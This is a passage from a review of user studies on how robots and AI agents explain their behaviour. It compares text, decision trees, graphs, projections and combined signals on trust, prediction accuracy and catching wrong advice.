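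A program then searches for the action sequence with the highest combined probability under the two models. Suppose the robot has just grasped the cap, and the grammar gives a probability of 0.6 to pushing and 0.4 to pinching. If the force model gives 0.2 to pushing and 0.7 to pinching, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12 for pushing and 0.28 for pinching, so the robot pinches. In tests with five bottles and 31 attempts on each, the combination succeeded significantly more often than either model alone.

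The 150 participants, in five groups of 30, watched the robot succeed once and fail once. Three groups also saw panels that changed as the robot worked. One panel lit up the robot's route through the grammar, and another coloured the gripper's palm from green for no force to red for strong force. The fourth group read a summary, after each video, of why the robot had succeeded or failed. The fifth saw only the videos. Everyone then rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle and watched a new attempt without any explanation, predicting each action from a list of eight. Edmonds and colleagues give these averages:

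| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |
| Force panel | 75.7 | 54% |
| Grammar panel | 81.9 | 64% |
| Both panels | 82.6 | 64% |

Trust was significantly higher with the grammar panel, alone or with the force panel, than with the text or no explanation. The text, the grammar panel and the two panels together all improved predictions significantly, and the text did not differ significantly from the panels. Individual scores varied so much that the true gap between the text and both panels together could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in favour of the text to 16 in favour of the panels. The five groups form ten pairs, and if the significance threshold were tightened to account for all ten comparisons, none of the differences in trust would be significant, but the improvements in prediction with the grammar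 panel still would be.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the panels accompanied every action, while the text appeared only at the end and gave less detail. The grammar panel also used words to name the actions. All participants had just watched the robot fail in one of two attempts, so it isn't obvious that a trust rating of 82 was a better judgement than one of 70.

The force panel did not significantly improve trust or predictions, although the force model was better than the grammar at opening the hardest of the three training bottles. The grammar panel alone produced almost as much trust as both panels together. People can evidently trust a display that leaves out something the robot needs to do its job well.

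### Learning how an agent usually behaves

Predicting one action from a signal is easier than learning a whole policy. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) compared four ways of presenting the policy of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane road. Each of the 231 participants received a decision tree, a text description, a simplified version of that description or a short program. All four came from the same tree, which makes this a much fairer test of format than the bottle experiment.

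People predicted what the car would do after each of four video clips, first without the explanation and then with it. According to the researchers' statistical model, those with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four answers right than those with the basic text, and 1.3 more than those with the simplified text. The car drove the same way whichever format people saw, so the difference must come from how easily they could look up the relevant rule. Someone using the tree can answer one question and ignore every other branch, while someone using the text has to find the right sentence.

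That advantage may not extend to everyone. People with little experience of computer science did better with the simplified text, relative to the tree and the program, than experienced people did. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, so this finding is hard to reconcile with a large overall advantage for trees. The size of the advantage may depend on how the statistical model treated experience. One participant said the program made them "second guess" their first answer, an effect that a test of correct predictions can only partly measure.

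Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, compared written summaries with video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks situations where a bad choice would cost the agent a lot. To write a summary, their system takes these steps:

1. Run the agent 50 times and convert each observation and action into a short description.
2. Give the descriptions, with the rewards so far, to a language model and ask it to summarise the agent's behaviour.
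3. Repeat this to get ten summaries, and measure how close each is in meaning to the average of all ten.
4. Keep the fifth closest, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

The experiment used three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it, one could see only a three-by-three area and one acted at random. Participants read a summary of an agent or watched 20 clips of it, then tried to pick out the same agent from three new videos. They did better than guessing with both formats, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats for any of the agents. For the agent with the three-by-three view, people who read the summary were more confident than those who watched the clips.

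This test may have favoured the clips, because people could match one video with another by how the movements looked, without understanding the policy. The three agents were also very different, and matching them is far easier than predicting what one will do in an unfamiliar room.

A different problem with the text was that a language model can invent patterns. Six graduate students who worked on such agents scored each point in the summaries as 1 if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was wrong, and the average was about 0.82. Every student who assessed one of the agents rejected the claim that it frequently checked for walls. Clips of real behaviour can't contain invented events, although viewers can still infer a false rule from them.

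Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behavior. But the language model had access only to observations, actions and rewards, not to the agent's Q-values or the internal workings of its policy. The reasons were therefore guesses, much like a viewer's own, though better written.

### Catching bad advice

A good explanation of an agent's advice should help people reject the advice when it is wrong. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had 30 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with blocked roads. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a feature map, which highlighted parts of the view ahead. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong, and their explanations mentioned or highlighted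 something irrelevant, such as the weather or the sky.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Less with sentences than with feature maps |
| Two mistakes in a row, relative to all mistakes | Fewer with trees than with sentences or feature maps |
| Time taken to decide | Longer with trees than with sentences or feature maps |

Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree helps people see why their last decision was wrong. Alternatively, the trees may have slowed people down, and any format that did so might have led people to repeat fewer mistakes.

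The task was closer to spotting a planted clue than to understanding an agent. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and told participants beforehand that a reason such as the weather or the radio meant the assistant was malfunctioning. Few formats could make the word "radio" easier to notice than a short sentence does. There were also only six possible sentences, and a few participants said they found it easier to memorise the correct explanations than to apply the rule. The result for sentences is therefore hard to generalise to a real robot, whose bad reasons would seldom be so obviously wrong.

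*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could spot errors in a language model's reasoning, which is a harder task. The model was answering puzzles, not choosing actions, so the results apply to agents only indirectly. They are useful because the researchers produced the text and the graph from the same argument, with the same statements in each. The graph rearranged the words rather than replacing them. Each box held a shortened statement, which expanded to the full sentence when the reader pointed at it, and coloured arrows showed which statements supported or opposed a conclusion.

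The 204 participants were divided among four groups, so that each person saw either text or graphs and either verbal or visual puzzles. In one verbal puzzle, they had to work out from a list of someone's movements when that person could have visited a park. In the visual puzzles, they had to complete a grid of patterns. They answered each of 15 questions, studied the model's reasoning and then answered again. For five of the questions, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. These are the differences that the graph made compared with the text, in percentage points:

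| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model's wrong answer | −14 | No clear difference |
| Overrode a wrong answer and chose the right one | +13 | −23 |
| Rejected the model's right answer | No clear difference | +19 |

The graph therefore improved people's judgement on one kind of puzzle and harmed it on the other. On hard verbal puzzles, it reduced how often people followed wrong answers by 20 points. Wang and colleagues found no benefit on easy ones and concluded that graphs help only when the reasoning is demanding. But each person saw just one easy puzzle with faulty reasoning, so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit on easy puzzles.

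Their explanation for the reversal is persuasive. In a verbal puzzle, each arrow stands for an inference that the reader can check. In a visual puzzle, the evidence is in the shapes, so a graph that describes them in abstract phrases forces the reader to translate between the phrases and the shapes. Participants asked for highlighting on the pictures themselves. The experiment therefore supports avoiding abstract graphs for visual problems, but it doesn't support avoiding pictures.

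### What people like and what helps them

Several of these experiments also asked people which format they preferred, or how they rated the one they had seen, but their answers poorly predicted which format helped them.

| Task | Format that helped more | Format that people favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a car's actions (Tambwekar and Gombolay) | Tree | Simplified text |
| Recognising an agent (Admoni and colleagues) | No significant difference | Text |
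| Avoiding repeated mistakes (Silva and colleagues) | Tree | Sentences |
| Verbal puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | Graph | Text |
| Visual puzzles (Wang and colleagues) | Text | Graph |

The preferences were often strong. In the experiment with the key and the door, 75.5% of people preferred the written summary to the clips. Silva and colleagues' participants ranked sentences above feature maps, and feature maps above trees. But the last row of the table shows that a liking for words doesn't fully explain people's preferences.

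One possible reason is that people mistake ease for understanding. On the visual puzzles, they spent an average of 28 seconds per question with the graphs and 37 with the text. They found the graphs more helpful but made worse decisions with them. But ease can't fully explain this, because people reported a higher workload with the graphs on both kinds of puzzle.

On the verbal puzzles, low ratings may have been a sign that the graphs were working. The graphs made the model's errors easier to see, and one participant said they stopped trusting the AI to be correct after finding an error. If an explanation exposes a bad decision, people may well be less satisfied with both the agent and the explanation. A designer who kept only the highest-rated formats could therefore remove the ones that reveal faults.

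The same gap can appear between two explanations with different layouts. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), a study of a robot that talks with groups of people, participants saw a hierarchical explanation and a flat one side by side for each of four clips. They accepted the hierarchical version for an average of 2.6 clips and the flat one for 1.5. Neither version made them better at predicting the robot's decisions.

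Preferences can also reflect how natural an explanation seems. In *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* (Ngo, 2024), people watched a real robot fail to pick up blocks, for instance because a block was too large for its gripper. The robot always looked at the block, and in some conditions it also moved its arm, projected an image onto the table or spoke. People rated speech as the closest to what a human would do, while the projection performed much like the gestures. The questionnaires measured impressions such as trust and conciseness, so they can't show whether hearing the robot speak helped people work out what had gone wrong.

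Individual preferences were no more reliable as a guide. In Silva and colleagues' first study, people did not perform best with the format they liked most. The researchers therefore built a system that balances the two. It keeps one set of probabilities for choosing a format that the person likes, P, and another for choosing a format with which the person makes few mistakes, T. The final probabilities are:

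λP + (1 − λ)T

A neural network predicts which way the person will turn. If it gives the correct turn a probability of 0.9, λ is 0.9, and the person's preferences count more than performance. If it gives a wrong turn a probability of 0.8, λ is 0.2, and performance counts more.

Suppose someone likes sentences but makes fewer mistakes with trees:

| | Sentence | Feature map | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
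| Preference, P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Performance, T | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Combined, when a right turn is likely (λ = 0.9) | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Combined, when a wrong turn is likely (λ = 0.2) | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

In a second study, with 60 people, participants accepted wrong advice less often from the balanced system than from one that followed only their preferences. They responded more favourably to the preference-only system during the drive, but took longer routes with it. The balanced system did not differ significantly from one that always used sentences, but that comparison included only 12 people, far too few to show that the two are equally good.

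Judging whether someone is about to make a mistake, as the balanced system must, also requires knowing the correct turn. A robot with that information could just recommend the turn. The method seems better suited to training people in advance, on cases where the designer already knows the answer.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much people had to take in. A sentence works well when the answer is a single item with a familiar name, as it was for the four-legged robot's next action and the planted clue at each junction. The same would be true of the delivery robot's reason at the fork, since "the doorway is busy" takes only a second or two to say. So whether someone wants to know the next action or the reason may matter less than it seems. A tree or graph works better when people have to find their way through many conditions, as with the self-driving car's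 policy or the harder verbal puzzles. However, the experiments behind this pattern differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet tested it by lengthening the same explanation step by step in both formats.

Some comparisons are much less informative than others because the explanations also differed in timing and content. The bottle experiment changed the medium, the timing and the amount of detail together. Researchers could separate these effects by giving one group a spoken commentary during the video and another a still picture of the grammar afterwards. Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment and the puzzle experiment kept the content the same, so they are better evidence about format. Both found cases in which a diagram worked better than text, and the puzzle experiment also found a case in which it worked worse.

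A diagram also has to fit what it represents. For the delivery robot's detour, a graph with an arrow from "crowd" to "risk" would repeat the mistake of the visual puzzles, because the passer-by would still have to connect the words with a place. A mark on a map would show the place directly.

Which format does best can depend on the measure, even within a single experiment. In the bottle experiment, panels beat text on trust but not clearly on prediction. In the simulated city, trees were the best format for avoiding repeated mistakes but the worst for speed. The office manager could reasonably accept a slower explanation if it led to fewer repeated mistakes, but someone about to meet the robot in a corridor would need a faster one.

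### Combining words with other channels

Words and pictures have different strengths, so an agent could use both. Cohen and colleagues tested pairs of signals that agreed, such as a lean to the left with a light on the left. Adding a second signal to text, audio or lights did not make people more accurate, but it raised their confidence slightly, to about 6.1 out of 7 when neither signal was body movement. People already interpreted text alone correctly 88% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Still, raising confidence without improving accuracy could be harmful if the robot is wrong.

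A second signal can also make the first harder to understand. Older people understood several of the robot cat's icons less well when it meowed at the same time. Repeating a message is probably most useful when people may miss one of the signals, for example because they are looking at their phones.

Two channels can also contradict each other unintentionally. The delivery robot might announce a right turn while swinging left to get round a chair. Cohen and colleagues created such conflicts deliberately, with text that announced a right turn while the robot's body turned left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, and their confidence fell further when body movement was one of the conflicting signals. Yet they were no less confident than people who had seen no signal, and their trust fell only slightly. The researchers had expected a stronger reaction. The weak one isn't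 reassuring, because people who notice a contradiction should become much less sure of what the robot will do.

Combining channels looks more promising when each one carries a different part of the explanation. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (2022) summarises an experiment in which 665 people tried to work out what a robot had done earlier and why. The robot replayed its movements, projected images onto its surroundings, spoke or combined these methods. All three together worked best overall, but the best single method depended on the question:

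- To find out why the robot had made a detour, 60% of people needed only the projection.
- To find out which section of a container the robot had wrongly put an object in, speech alone gave people a quick answer.
- To find out where the robot had grasped an object it had misidentified, the physical replay was slow but accurate. Projection and speech gave more people a quick answer, but also left more people without one.

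These results fit the idea that places are easier to show and named items are easier to say. The detour is especially similar to the delivery robot's case. But a projection that is enough for 60% of people leaves 40% without the reason, so a short phrase would be worth adding. The experiment's results on trust and workload were inconclusive.

*Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) proposes a similar division of labour. A flashing light or a vibration attracts attention, speech gives a short summary, and a projection supplies detail if the person asks for it. The robot can also point to the relevant object with its arm while speaking. The reasoning is that people can listen and look at the same time, but can't follow two streams of speech at once. This is an untested design proposal. At the fork, the delivery robot could chime, say "Doorway busy", and project its map only for people who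 stop to look. Most passers-by would then spend about a second on the explanation, while those who stopped could see both routes.

The order in which people receive detail may matter as much as the number of channels. Wang and colleagues' participants rated the option to expand parts of the graph as needed at 5.7 out of 7, the highest of any design feature. Ratings in that experiment were a poor guide to people's decisions, but this one is consistent with the earlier strategy-game experiment, in which people with the fullest explanations ran out of time most often.

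People can also check words against pictures. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern that a language model describes, so that people can see the behaviour behind the claim. If a summary wrongly described an agent as frequently checking for walls, viewers could notice that it never did so in the clips. The search for clips in the agent's recorded runs would have to include counterexamples, because a language model that had invented a pattern might otherwise pick only the few moments that seemed to confirm it.
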